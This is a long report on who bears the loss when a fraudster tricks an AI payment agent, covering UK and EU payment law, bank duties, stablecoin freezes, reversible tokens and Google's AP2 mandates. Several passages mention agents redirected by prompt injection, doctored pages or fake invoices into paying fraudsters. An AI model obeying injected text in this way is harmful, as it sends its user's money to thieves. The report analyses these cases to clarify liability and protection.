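Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give that consent in the form and by the procedure agreed with their bank.

If she did not consent, the bank must refund her by the end of the business day after it learns of the unauthorized payment. It can wait longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them in writing under the money-laundering rules. She must tell the bank without undue delay once she discovers the payment, and no later than 13 months after the money left her account.

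When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove she consented. This helps the householder, because a manipulated payment leaves the same login record as a genuine one.

A payer may have to bear up to £35 of an unauthorized payment made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument. She owes nothing if she could not have detected the problem beforehand, as in Case A. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence.

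### Does standing permission count as consent?

The bank would argue that the householder consented when she connected the agent to her account and told it to pay. The Regulations let people approve a series of payments in advance, and an agent that needed fresh consent for every payment wouldn't be much use. The bank also can't see what she told the agent, only that an order arrived through the agreed procedure.

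Case law gives some support to judging consent by procedure. In *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026), Lord Justice Foxton reviewed a case in which a fraudster set up a company under a stolen identity and emptied its account. The High Court had held that the company's transfers were authorized under an earlier version of the Regulations, even though the fraudster had ordered them. The Court of Appeal heard no argument on how that finding affected the bank's other duties, and the case did not involve an AI agent.

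The householder can reply that following the agreed procedure is necessary for valid consent but not enough. She agreed to one payment, to her contractor, and the transfer to a stranger was neither that payment nor part of any series she had approved. This argument depends on how specific her instruction was. If she had told the agent to pay whatever invoices came in, the bank could more plausibly say that the fraudster's demand was part of an approved series.

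Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. She has not specifically authorized any purchase, so it is unclear which purchases would be unauthorized. The law firm suggests that regulators might ask first whether the user authorized the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether each payment fell within them.

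Case A would fail the second part of that test because the householder named her payee. Case B would pass both parts because the agent broke no instruction. A two-part test would therefore not help someone whose agent was cheated while staying within its limits.

The householder is better off if the agent provider is a regulated payment initiation service, a firm that sends payment orders to a customer's bank at her request. Such a provider must not change the amount, the payee or any other detail she specified. The provider could argue that she gave only the contractor's name and left it to find the account number. But if the payment was unauthorized, her own bank must first refund the £2,000, so she would not have to sue the provider. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider is liable.

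Another rule could help when a trick changes only the price. For payments that the payee collects, such as card payments, payers have eight weeks to claim back an authorized payment if they did not specify the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. If an agent told to reorder printer ink pays £180 because of a doctored page, and its user normally spends £30, the user might have a claim. The bank could argue, however, that the agent specified the exact amount on the user's behalf at checkout.

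### Losing the refund by sharing a login

Even if the payment was unauthorized, the bank may argue that the householder lost her right to a refund by giving the agent her login. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. They must also follow the bank's terms for using them, provided those terms are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate.

Under this exception, an intentional breach may be a greater risk for people who use agents than gross negligence, the subject of most of the debate. If the bank's terms forbid sharing a login with outside software and she knowingly shared hers, the bank need not show that she was careless. The Regulations also do not expressly require the breach to have caused the loss, though a court might read in that requirement. She could argue that a blanket ban on agents is disproportionate, especially because banks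 must accept orders from regulated payment initiation firms.

A ban would therefore help both sides. The householder could argue that an order from forbidden software was not consent in the agreed form, and the bank could argue that she lost her protection by using the software.

Unless she acted fraudulently, the householder owes nothing for an unauthorized payment if her bank failed to require strong customer authentication where the law demanded it. This check requires at least two of something she knows, something she has and something she is. As Pinsent Masons point out, an agent cannot supply its user's fingerprint. If the bank let the agent's unauthorized payment through without a required check, it would have to refund her even if she had been grossly negligent.

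The same protection applies when someone uses a card or other payment instrument for most kinds of distance purchase, normally including online shopping. It matters little in Case B, because the user probably authorized the purchase.

Suppose instead that the bank asks the householder to confirm the payment on her phone, and she approves it without realizing that the account number is the fraudster's. She would then find it much harder to argue that the payment was unauthorized, but she would look more like an ordinary scam victim, because she was mistaken about whose account she was paying.

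### Must the scammer deceive a person?

Judges describe authorized push payment fraud as a deception of the account holder. According to Foxton, its essential feature is that the fraudster persuades the victim to authorize payments from her own account. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) similarly refers to a victim induced by fraud to authorize a payment.

On a plain reading, this excludes Case A, because nobody persuaded the householder of anything. But both descriptions come from cases about deceived people, and neither court had to decide what happens when a fraudster deceives software.

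The householder could compare herself with a very small firm, which the refund requirement also covers. A firm can only be deceived through the people who work for it, and if a bookkeeper falls for a fake invoice, it would be strange to refuse the refund because the owner never read the invoice. She could say that her agent did the bookkeeper's job. The bank would answer that the bookkeeper is a person who formed a false belief, and that regulators should decide whether to extend the scheme to faulty software.

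Pinsent Masons expects regulators will probably need to extend the scheme to cover agents manipulated through prompt injection or product listings, which suggests the firm doubts that the scheme clearly covers them now. Extending it would also reopen the question of who pays, because the weakness might lie in the agent's software rather than in anything either bank did.

### The gap between the two regimes

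A bank could refuse a customer a refund for an unauthorized payment because the agent acted with her permission, and also refuse her a scam refund because nobody deceived her. It would then be attributing the agent's decision to her but not the agent's mistake. A court might not accept both arguments, but the two refund regimes have separate tests, and a payment that fails one does not automatically pass the other.

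The table shows what the householder would bear of the £2,000 if nobody recovers it.

| Legal view of the payment | Householder bears |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized, and she kept to her security duties | £0 |
| Unauthorized, but she broke those duties intentionally or through gross negligence | Normally £2,000 |
| Authorized, and eligible for a scam refund | Up to £100 |
| Authorized, and not eligible for a scam refund | £2,000 |

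She should therefore report the payment as unauthorized and ask for a scam refund as a fallback. The first claim has no £100 excess or £85,000 cap, and it should produce a refund sooner. The cap would matter if an agent sent £200,000 to the wrong account during a house purchase, because a scam refund would leave the buyer at least £115,000 short unless her bank chose to pay more than it had to.

Larger businesses and people who send money abroad have no such fallback, as RPC's *Payment fraud* notes. If their payment counts as authorized, they must rely on their contract with the bank or sue someone.

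### Philipp v Barclays

The householder's contract might help her even if neither refund regime does. *Philipp*, the Supreme Court case about the couple deceived into sending £700,000 abroad, also covers orders that someone else gives on a customer's behalf. Mrs Philipp had ordered both transfers at a branch and confirmed each by phone, but argued that Barclays should have stopped them because the circumstances were suspicious.

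Mrs Philipp relied on an earlier case, *Quincecare*, in which a company's chairman had told its bank to move company money for his own dishonest purposes. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (full judgment in the National Archives), Lord Leggatt explained such cases through the ordinary law of agency. Someone with power to give payment orders for another person has no authority to defraud that person. The bank can usually rely on the appearance of authority, but it loses this protection if a reasonable banker would have checked first. If it pays without checking and the order proves to be unauthorized, it cannot charge the payment to the customer's account. The customer doesn't have to prove that a check would have exposed the fraud.

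None of this helped Mrs Philipp, because she gave the orders herself. But the court said the principle protects individuals as well as companies, wherever one person has authority to give payment orders for another. The householder's order came from an AI agent, so at first sight her position is closer to that of the company in *Quincecare* than to Mrs Philipp's.

As under US law, much depends on whether a court treats the agent's provider as acting for the customer or treats the agent as merely her tool. If the agent was a tool, she gave the order herself and is in the same position as Mrs Philipp.

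Unlike the human agents in these cases, who were also thieves, a tricked AI agent takes nothing for itself. The householder would do better to argue that the payment went beyond her instruction. Lord Leggatt's judgment treats an agent's authority as depending on what the agent and the person it acts for have agreed, and she agreed only to a payment to her contractor. She would still need to show that something should have made the bank check. A £2,000 transfer to a new payee is probably too ordinary for that. Her case would be much better if other victims had already reported the account, or if it was held in a different name from the contractor's.

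Another part of the judgment favors the householder. Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that she had not really intended the payments because a fraudster had lied to her. Lord Leggatt rejected this, since a person who acts on a false belief still intends the act. The householder, however, never formed an intention to pay the fraudster's account, so this reasoning does not count against her. The distinction also supports her argument about consent under the 2017 Regulations.

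The court also discussed, but did not adopt, an Australian test under which a bank should not carry out an order if it would know that the customer would object once she learned what the bank knows. Mrs Philipp could not have used it, because she already knew the size and destination of her payments. The householder, by contrast, did not know where her money was going, though her bank did.

It is unclear how far this applies to automated payments. Foxton observed that bank staff had handled the orders in the leading cases, and declined to say what happens when computers alone process a payment. Most payments by AI agents will probably work that way. Stewarts' *Artificial intelligence bank oversight and the Quincecare duty* notes that banks already use AI to detect unusual activity. If such a system flagged the householder's payment and the bank sent it anyway, she could argue that the bank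 had reason to check.

Foxton also left open whether a payment that counts as authorized under the Regulations can still breach the bank's common-law duty. The High Court judge in that case thought it could. If he was right, the householder might lose her claim under the Regulations but win one under her contract.

Banks can limit this route through their terms. In *Philipp*, Barclays had reserved a right to refuse payments it reasonably linked to fraud, but the Supreme Court distinguished that right from a duty to refuse them. The court left open whether a bank must try promptly to recall a fraudulent payment. That question is still unsettled, partly because later claims against Starling and Revolut ended before trial, according to RPC.

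### What the Treasury and regulators have said

In its consultation, which ran from July to October 2026, the Treasury acknowledges that the 2017 Regulations predate modern AI and may not work well for agents. Question 15, on agents, covers consent, liability and authentication. The government wants Britain to lead the world in agent payments, but the consultation includes no proposal for who should pay when somebody tricks an agent.

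The government also plans to let payment initiation firms lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. A bank or court could then compare a disputed payment with a definite record of what the customer allowed. But if the mandate named the contractor without giving his account number, the dispute in Case A would remain.

The government is also giving the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main financial regulator, responsibility for detailed authentication rules. The exception that protects a grossly negligent customer when her bank skips a required check refers to the existing rules. Unless the new rules preserve that protection, a change meant to make payments easier could also reduce refunds.

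Banks can already delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect authorized push payment fraud and need time to contact the customer. If a payment made by a tricked agent does not count as this type of fraud, the gap between the regimes could also limit a bank's power to stop it.

The householder has even less protection in the stablecoin variant of Case A. The UK does not yet regulate stablecoins as a means of payment. The government intends to extend the payment rules to tokens issued in Britain and perhaps to some from countries with similar rules. A householder whose agent pays in any other foreign-issued token would still not be covered.

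Regulators have become more willing to consider special rules. For years the Bank of England said that existing frameworks were enough for AI. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Under the present rules, a refund depends mostly on whether a person approved the payment.

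Pinsent Masons report that Breeden listed consent to multiple payments and liability for fraudulent ones among the biggest problems. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has said that accountability must remain clear when firms use agents. A review by Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, is expected to lead the regulator to reconsider which companies it supervises, which could eventually bring more agent providers under the payment rules. A practical obstacle is that the systems for identifying agents are fragmented and often don't work with one another, according to *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

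### The new EU Payment Services Regulation

Britain's 2017 Regulations implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive before Brexit, so the arguments about consent and shared logins are broadly similar in EU countries. The EU is replacing that directive with a third directive and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state.

The European Commission proposed the package in June 2023, and negotiators published the agreed texts on April 23, 2026, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected formal adoption by early summer, but the Council, which represents the member states, adopted both texts only on October 29, by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A few days later, the European Parliament's tracker still listed the Council's position as awaited. The Council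 and Parliament must both adopt the texts before they can become law, according to William Fry's *PSD3 PSR final compromise texts are published*.

According to Clifford Chance, the Regulation introduces stricter authentication rules, more sharing of fraud information and free verification of the payee for all credit transfers. Verification compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. In Case A, this could reveal that the account did not belong to the contractor, but it would help only if someone acted on the warning. An agent already tricked by the fraudster's message might still make the payment.

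The Regulation also links refunds to a bank's failure to monitor payments for fraud, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. This could matter more for manipulated payments than any new definition of consent. A suspicious transfer looks much the same to the bank whether the fraudster deceived the customer or her software, so basing refunds on what the bank should have noticed could avoid part of the British problem. A refund would depend largely on whether a court thought monitoring should have caught a single €2,000 payment.

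These rules do not apply yet. The Regulation takes effect 20 days after publication and generally applies 21 months after that, and the payee verification rules apply after 27 months. Even if the EU published it in December 2026, most of it would not apply until autumn 2028, and the payee verification rules would not apply until spring 2029.

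## Can a blockchain payment be undone?

Once a blockchain has confirmed a payment, the sender cannot cancel it and has no bank or card network to complain to. Some stolen money has still come back because a stablecoin issuer froze it, an exchange blocked the thief's account, a network rewrote its records, or the thief agreed to return it. But the best-known recoveries involved millions of dollars. Someone whose agent sends 2,000 in stablecoins to a fraudster will probably never get it back.

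### What finality means

A blockchain transfer begins as a short message, such as "send 2,000 tokens from this address to that one", signed with the private key that controls the sending address. The network's computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough tokens. They then add the transfer to a block, a batch of transactions that also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block. Altering an old transfer would change all the later fingerprints, so the other computers would reject the altered version.

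A sender who notices a mistake within seconds can sometimes replace the transfer before it is added to a block. After that, a competing block may still replace a very recent one, and Ethereum usually takes about 15 minutes to treat a block as final. This delay rarely helps the payer, because the network can add the same signed transfer to another block.

Algithami describes the signing key as a bearer asset, meaning whoever holds it controls the money. Courts can ask whether the householder in Case A authorized the payment to the fraudster, but the network checks only the signature, and her agent's signature is valid. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add that the ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them. Someone investigating Case A would see an ordinary payment between two addresses.

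### Paying over the web with x402

Agents can pay for things online through x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) cites an estimate that x402 was handling payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026. For example, when an agent requests a paid file, the seller's server replies with the web's "402 Payment Required" code, a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats the request with it attached. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the sale, checks the signature and submits the transfer. The seller then supplies the file.

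x402's *Exact* documents a fixed-price version of the protocol, in which the buyer signs for exactly the advertised amount. Nobody can then raise the price, but a dishonest seller can still advertise an inflated one, and Stantchev warns that an agent with no spending limit may pay it. Stantchev also worries that a thief could intercept a signature and charge the agent twice. That seems less likely, because the protocol's technical specification, *Scheme*, describes the authorizations as single-use.

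Zhang and colleagues explain that a payment in the x402 protocol is complete once it is on the blockchain, even if the seller delivers nothing. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a draft standard, notes that the base specification defines three messages but no standard life cycle for a payment. If the user in Case B had paid the fraudulent shop this way, he would have had no chargeback for the missing appliance.

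Refunds therefore depend on the seller. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a similar system from the payments company Stripe, has no refund procedure of its own, according to MPP's *Refunds*. In its basic payment flow, the seller sends the money back to the buyer's address. AlgoVoi's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) proposes a standard record of full, partial and rejected refunds for x402 but doesn't cover how to resolve disputes. x402station's *x402-signals v0.2.0* (2026) lets sellers publish refund information that agents can read. An agent could use these tools to get its money back from an honest seller whose server had crashed, but a fraudulent seller would ignore them.

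### When a stablecoin issuer freezes tokens

The two largest stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens every address holds. The issuer can add an address to a blocklist, after which nobody can move the tokens it holds. If the issuer blocks the thief's address, the payment stays on the ledger, but the thief can't spend the tokens still held there.

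A freeze can happen quickly. On October 29, 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korea. Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within about an hour of the theft, according to the analytics firm TRM Labs in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

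Returning the money takes much longer. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026), drawing on court filings, explains that Circle froze about $1.1 billion of the stolen USDC but cannot move it out of the thieves' addresses. Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens to the US government if a court orders forfeiture. The government asked for that order on November 23, almost four weeks after the theft. Even if the government wins, it will receive the tokens first, and nobody has yet decided how much Binance will get.

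A victim in Wisconsin had less success recovering a smaller sum. ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, reports that a fake romance led him to put part of his savings into a bogus investment platform. In August 2025 a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it had no technical means to do this, and prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanor for disobeying the order. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

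The replacement plan in the Binance case suggests that an issuer can get around the technical obstacle by leaving the old tokens frozen forever and issuing new ones, which has almost the same effect as destroying and replacing them. Circle told the Wisconsin court that it had recently reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on such a method, but it did not tell ICIJ whether it could use the method for the Wisconsin victim. Tether's software can destroy frozen tokens, and the company says it has reissued $1.1 billion worth of tokens that criminals had obtained.

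Prosecutors in New York suspect a financial motive for Circle's reluctance. Circle keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. One researcher counted at least 119 million frozen USDC before the Binance theft, and at a 4% return, the reserves for those tokens would earn nearly $5 million a year.

### Should an issuer freeze tokens without a court order?

Circle says it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, but Tether grants some police requests without a court order. The difference matters because a stablecoin transfer takes seconds, while a court order can take days or weeks.

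Circle's policy drew heavy criticism after hackers stole $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on April 1, 2026. The hackers converted much of the money into USDC. Blockchain investigator ZachXBT, cited by ForkLog, found that they moved about 232 million USDC to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer system, in more than 100 transactions over six hours. Another researcher, quoted by Unchained, said the hackers held USDC for one to three hours before converting it. Circle froze none of the USDC that passed through its system.

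Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing customers' money at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest asked in The Defiant why an issuer should freeze the Drift hacker's wallet but not a lesser fraudster's. He conceded that the stolen money would probably help pay for North Korean weapons.

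The worry about discretion is reasonable, but Circle's terms already let it block addresses that it decides, in its sole discretion, may be tied to illegal activity, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*. In the Binance case, Circle froze tokens about two weeks before US authorities obtained a restraining order on November 12, although it may have had another legal request by then.

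Freezes can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets Tether and Circle targeted after the theft did not belong to the hackers.

Drift's customers may still get much of their money back. Tether put up $127.5 million in loans and grants for the platform's recovery, and Drift promised to add some of its own revenue. This would reimburse customers without reversing the original payments. Tether gained a customer by helping, since Drift will use USDT when it reopens.

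### Freezing deposits at an exchange

A thief who wants ordinary money often has to sell the stolen tokens on an exchange, which can freeze his account. The exchange decides whether to freeze it, often at the request of the police, and has to act before he withdraws the money. In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. The next month, the exchange Binance said it had recovered $5.8 million of this, less than 1%, from 86 accounts.

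An exchange may still be the householder's best hope in the stablecoin variant of Case A. Many exchanges check their customers' identities, so tracing the tokens to an account there could give the police a name. But fraudsters also use accounts opened by other people, and a freeze can lock up the money of an honest customer who accepted stolen tokens in a sale. That customer may have to argue with a private company in another country to get it back.

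### Rewriting the ledger

The people who run a blockchain can change its records if enough of them agree. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ETH, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, and in that time Ethereum's developers wrote software that moved it to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network switched to this version on July 20, but a minority kept the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

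A smaller group can act faster. In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that confirm its transactions, refused to process transfers from the thieves' addresses. This trapped about $160 million, and a vote a week later approved its return.

After the Binance theft, the Arbitrum network's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, moved stolen assets without the thieves' private key. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic that Tether, Circle and the council had together frozen or seized about 44% of the stolen $6.43 billion, or roughly $2.8 billion, by November 5.

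Opponents argue that anyone who can take a thief's tokens can also take an honest person's, perhaps under pressure from a government. Many people use blockchains because no one is supposed to have this power. Fairness is also a problem, because a network may rewrite its records for a $50 million theft but will not for a $2,000 invoice.

### Bargaining with the thief

Victims sometimes persuade a thief to return the money by letting him keep part of it. The lending platform Euler lost about $197 million in March 2023. It offered to let the attacker keep 10%, then offered a $1 million reward for information leading to his arrest. Within about three weeks he had returned everything that could be recovered. In the Grok theft, the attacker sent back about 80%.

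Only the thief can decide to return the money, and he has less reason to do so once he has hidden it. Critics object that paying him 10% rewards theft. The victim also usually can't promise that prosecutors won't pursue him. An individual who has lost 2,000 has little to bargain with, whereas Euler could offer a large reward and had a whole industry watching the stolen money.

### Tokens designed to be reversible

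Stolen tokens rarely stay at the address that first received them. The thief can split them among many addresses, or swap them with a trader who doesn't know where they came from. A reversal can then repay the victim only by taking tokens from someone else, who may be innocent.

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes a Stanford design for reversing Ethereum transfers that are disputed within a short window, for example four days. The victim submits evidence and a deposit. A randomly chosen panel of perhaps 12 judges decides within a day or two whether to freeze the disputed tokens. After a trial, which may take weeks or months, the judges return the tokens or release them.

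Judges receive the same pay however they vote, and their identities stay secret until all of them have voted, which makes them harder to bribe. The deposit discourages false claims. The victim loses it if the panel rejects the request to freeze, and if she loses the later trial, the deposit can be used to compensate the other side. Earlier designs simply let a sender recall a payment within 30 days, so a buyer could receive a service and then take the money back.

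The program traces stolen tokens by giving each address an obligation, the amount for which it is responsible:

frozen at an address = the smaller of its obligation and its available balance

passed on = obligation − amount frozen − tokens already cashed out there

Suppose the fraudster in Case A receives 2,000 tokens, sends 900 to a second address, then sends 600 to a third and keeps 500. The program freezes his 500 and traces the other 1,500, starting with his most recent payment. It assigns 600 to the third address and 900 to the second. If the second address has already sent 400 of its tokens to a fourth, the program freezes 500 at the second and 400 at the fourth. The frozen total is then 2,000 tokens: 500 at the fraudster's address, 500 at the second, 600 at the third and 400 at the fourth.

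The rule can produce odd results when stolen tokens are mixed with legitimate ones. For example, a trader has 10 tokens of his own and receives 10 stolen ones. If he empties his account by paying 10 to Ann and later 10 to Bob, the program freezes all of Bob's tokens and none of Ann's. The researchers admit that this may seem unfair, but nobody can say which tokens were stolen. They also show that splitting the obligation evenly can freeze less than the full stolen amount.

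Swaps into other currencies need a different solution, because the program can't freeze a currency it does not control. Each account therefore has two balances, one for recently received tokens that a panel could still take back and one for older tokens that it no longer can. A trader who gives up ordinary ETH would accept only the older tokens or wait four days before completing the swap. Much of the protection against theft would come from this delay, because thieves need to sell quickly, but it would also inconvenience honest people who want to sell tokens they have just received. Two reversible tokens could trade immediately, because the panel could reverse both sides. Wang and colleagues therefore expect that the spread of a few such tokens would push others to become reversible too.

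The design would help the householder only if she noticed the fraud within four days. She would also have to convince the judges that the transfer was unauthorized, and they would face the same question about her agent's authority that courts find difficult. The cost might also matter, since a dispute over $2,000 would cost $600 if each of 12 judges charged $50.

The Defiant's *Academic Proposal to Make Ethereum Transactions Reversible Divides DeFi Community* reported that most of the Ethereum community criticized the proposal. Some issuers have since shown interest. In September 2025, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the *Financial Times* that the company was considering ways to reverse fraudulent payments. Earlier that year, Circle had released a Refund Protocol, which according to Eco adds a dispute window to USDC payments. It protects only payments made through it, so it would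 not help in Case A, where the fraudster would give the agent an ordinary address.

### Which consumer laws apply?

In the United States, Regulation E requires financial institutions to refund unauthorized transfers from a consumer's account. If the householder or her agent holds the private key, there is no such institution to ask for a refund. If a company holds the stablecoins for her, it is less clear whether Regulation E applies. In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal court in New York accepted that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the law behind Regulation E. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret the law as covering stablecoins but withdrew the proposal that May. Even if Regulation E applied, she would have to overcome the objection that her agent had authority to pay.

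The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, does not entitle a holder to a refund if their agent is tricked. It requires issuers to hold reserves, redeem tokens for dollars, and be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. That last requirement could make it harder for an issuer to tell a court that it has no technical way to help. The Act takes effect no later than January 2027.

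British payment rules do not yet cover stablecoins either, although the UK government created a licensing regime for British issuers in 2026. The government plans to extend those rules, but the extension would exclude USDC, which Circle issues under American and EU law, unless the Treasury formally recognized one of those regimes. The government treats tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a blockchain, as ordinary deposits, so their holders can complain to a bank.

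The refund scheme for tricked payers does not cover the stablecoin transfer or the earlier bank transfer the householder used to buy her stablecoins from an exchange.

A user who buys USDC with a credit card probably loses the card's protection when his agent spends the USDC at a fraudulent shop, because the exchange delivered the USDC he paid for. The same applies to other wallets loaded from a credit card.

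### Case A, minute by minute

Suppose the agent pays the contractor's invoice with 2,000 USDC from a wallet whose key it controls. The fraudster acts quickly, and the householder doesn't learn of the problem until the contractor complains.

| Time | What happens | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | The agent signs the transfer | A check before signing |
| Seconds later | The network confirms it | Circle could freeze the fraudster's address, but nobody has reported him |
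| Minute 3 | He swaps the USDC for ETH | A freeze would now hit whoever took the USDC, and ETH has no issuer to freeze it |
| Minute 10 | He sends the ETH to an exchange | The exchange could freeze his account if someone traced the money there |
| Minute 40 | He sells the ETH and withdraws the cash | The police could look for him through the exchange's records |
| Day 4 | Nothing | A four-day dispute window would close, if the token had one |
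| Day 12 | The contractor asks for his money | The householder can report the theft and pay someone to trace it |

An immediate alert would improve her chances only slightly. If she saw the payment at minute 1, she would have two minutes to get Circle to act, and Circle would want a legal order. With USDT, a police request might be enough, but she would still have to find an officer willing to make it. She would have a better chance of a freeze if the fraudster held the tokens for an hour or more, as the Drift thieves did. After a freeze, she would still need someone to issue replacement tokens. The Wisconsin victim had not managed to get them, even with a court order and a loss almost 200 times as large.

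If none of this works, she bears the whole loss. If the agent had paid by bank transfer, she could have argued that the payment was unauthorized and that her bank should refund it.

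## What can a signed record of the user's instruction prove?

Many disputes over an agent's payment depend on what the user told the agent, and often only the agent provider has a full record of that. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives merchants and payment companies a signed record of the user's instruction, called a mandate, that they can check themselves. A mandate can prove that a payment stayed within limits the user approved, but not that the agent chose the payment without being tricked. It may also make a refund harder to get.

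### How AP2 works

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signatures on two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, amount and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money, such as the user's digital wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Both mandates contain a code computed from the merchant's offer, so a thief can't attach the approval to a different purchase.

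If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs an offer for it. The agent then drafts the checkout and payment mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software instead of a language model, shows them to the user. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and takes the payment. The merchant and its processor then issue signed receipts.

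If the user will be away, she approves "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. When the agent finds one, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key, which the open mandates identify. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase meets her conditions.

Those conditions can cover the shop, the items, the payee, the amount, the dates and a total budget. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent may buy one pair of a particular sneaker from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent finds the pair for $199.

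### Who signs for the user?

Under AP2, either the user signs the mandate with a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant and payment companies trust, or the agent provider signs it with its own key after the user approves it on a screen the provider controls.

The provider's signature is the provider's statement that the user agreed. A merchant may accept that. But if the user says she never approved anything, the provider is vouching for itself, and an arbiter would want other evidence, such as a log of the fingerprint check.

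The agent drafts the mandate, and the user approves it. If the agent has already read an attacker's text, it could draft a mandate that suits the attacker, and the user would have to notice the problem on the approval screen.

### The card networks' versions

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification, also creates a signed chain of evidence that an agent did only what its user authorized. Mastercard developed it with Google to work alongside AP2. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, says AP2 covers how companies define and share the user's permission, while Verifiable Intent covers how they prove it. The two overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence.

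Google and Mastercard contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning the systems into payment standards.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a separate draft framework for agent payments. The framework would let companies involved in a card payment look up what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

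### What the records show in a dispute

FBT Gibbons lists five gaps in the record that could decide a dispute over an agent's purchase. AP2 fills some of them.

| What an arbiter may need to know | What AP2 records |
|---|---|
| What the user told the agent | The purchase or limits she approved, but not the conversation |
| What the agent was allowed to do at that moment | The open mandates, if she was away |
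| Why the agent chose this purchase | Nothing |
| What terms the merchant offered | The offer the merchant signed |
| How the payment was authorized | The payment mandate and receipt |

The signed record leaves out the conversation partly for privacy, since the documentation lists users' prompts among the things AP2 should protect. The agent provider may still have the conversation and a log of the agent's steps. To find out whether someone tricked the agent, an arbiter would have to ask the provider for them.

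The AP2 records may be split among several parties. The merchant and the agent can supply the checkout mandate, while the payment companies can supply the payment mandate. A card issuer handling a complaint about the wrong goods might have to get the list of goods from the merchant it is investigating. The specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep these records, how an arbiter obtains them or how they affect the outcome.

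In Case B, the user could produce the fraudulent shop's signed offer of the appliance for $400, which would be useful if the shop's website had disappeared. The mandates don't show that anything was delivered, so they would not defeat his claim that the appliance never arrived.

An honest shop would benefit more. If a customer falsely claimed to have ordered a different model, the shop could show the mandate for the one it sent. Sanjay Saraf of the payments company Fiserv expects Verifiable Intent to help merchants "strengthen dispute outcomes", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. But the same evidence would count against a customer whose agent had been tricked into ordering the wrong model.

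A dishonest shop can also exploit the way AP2 divides the checks. The merchant checks whether the goods match the user's conditions, while the payment companies check the payee and the amount. The shop could therefore ignore a mismatch in the goods. An arbiter with both mandates could discover this, but only after the shop had the money.

### The January 2026 attack study

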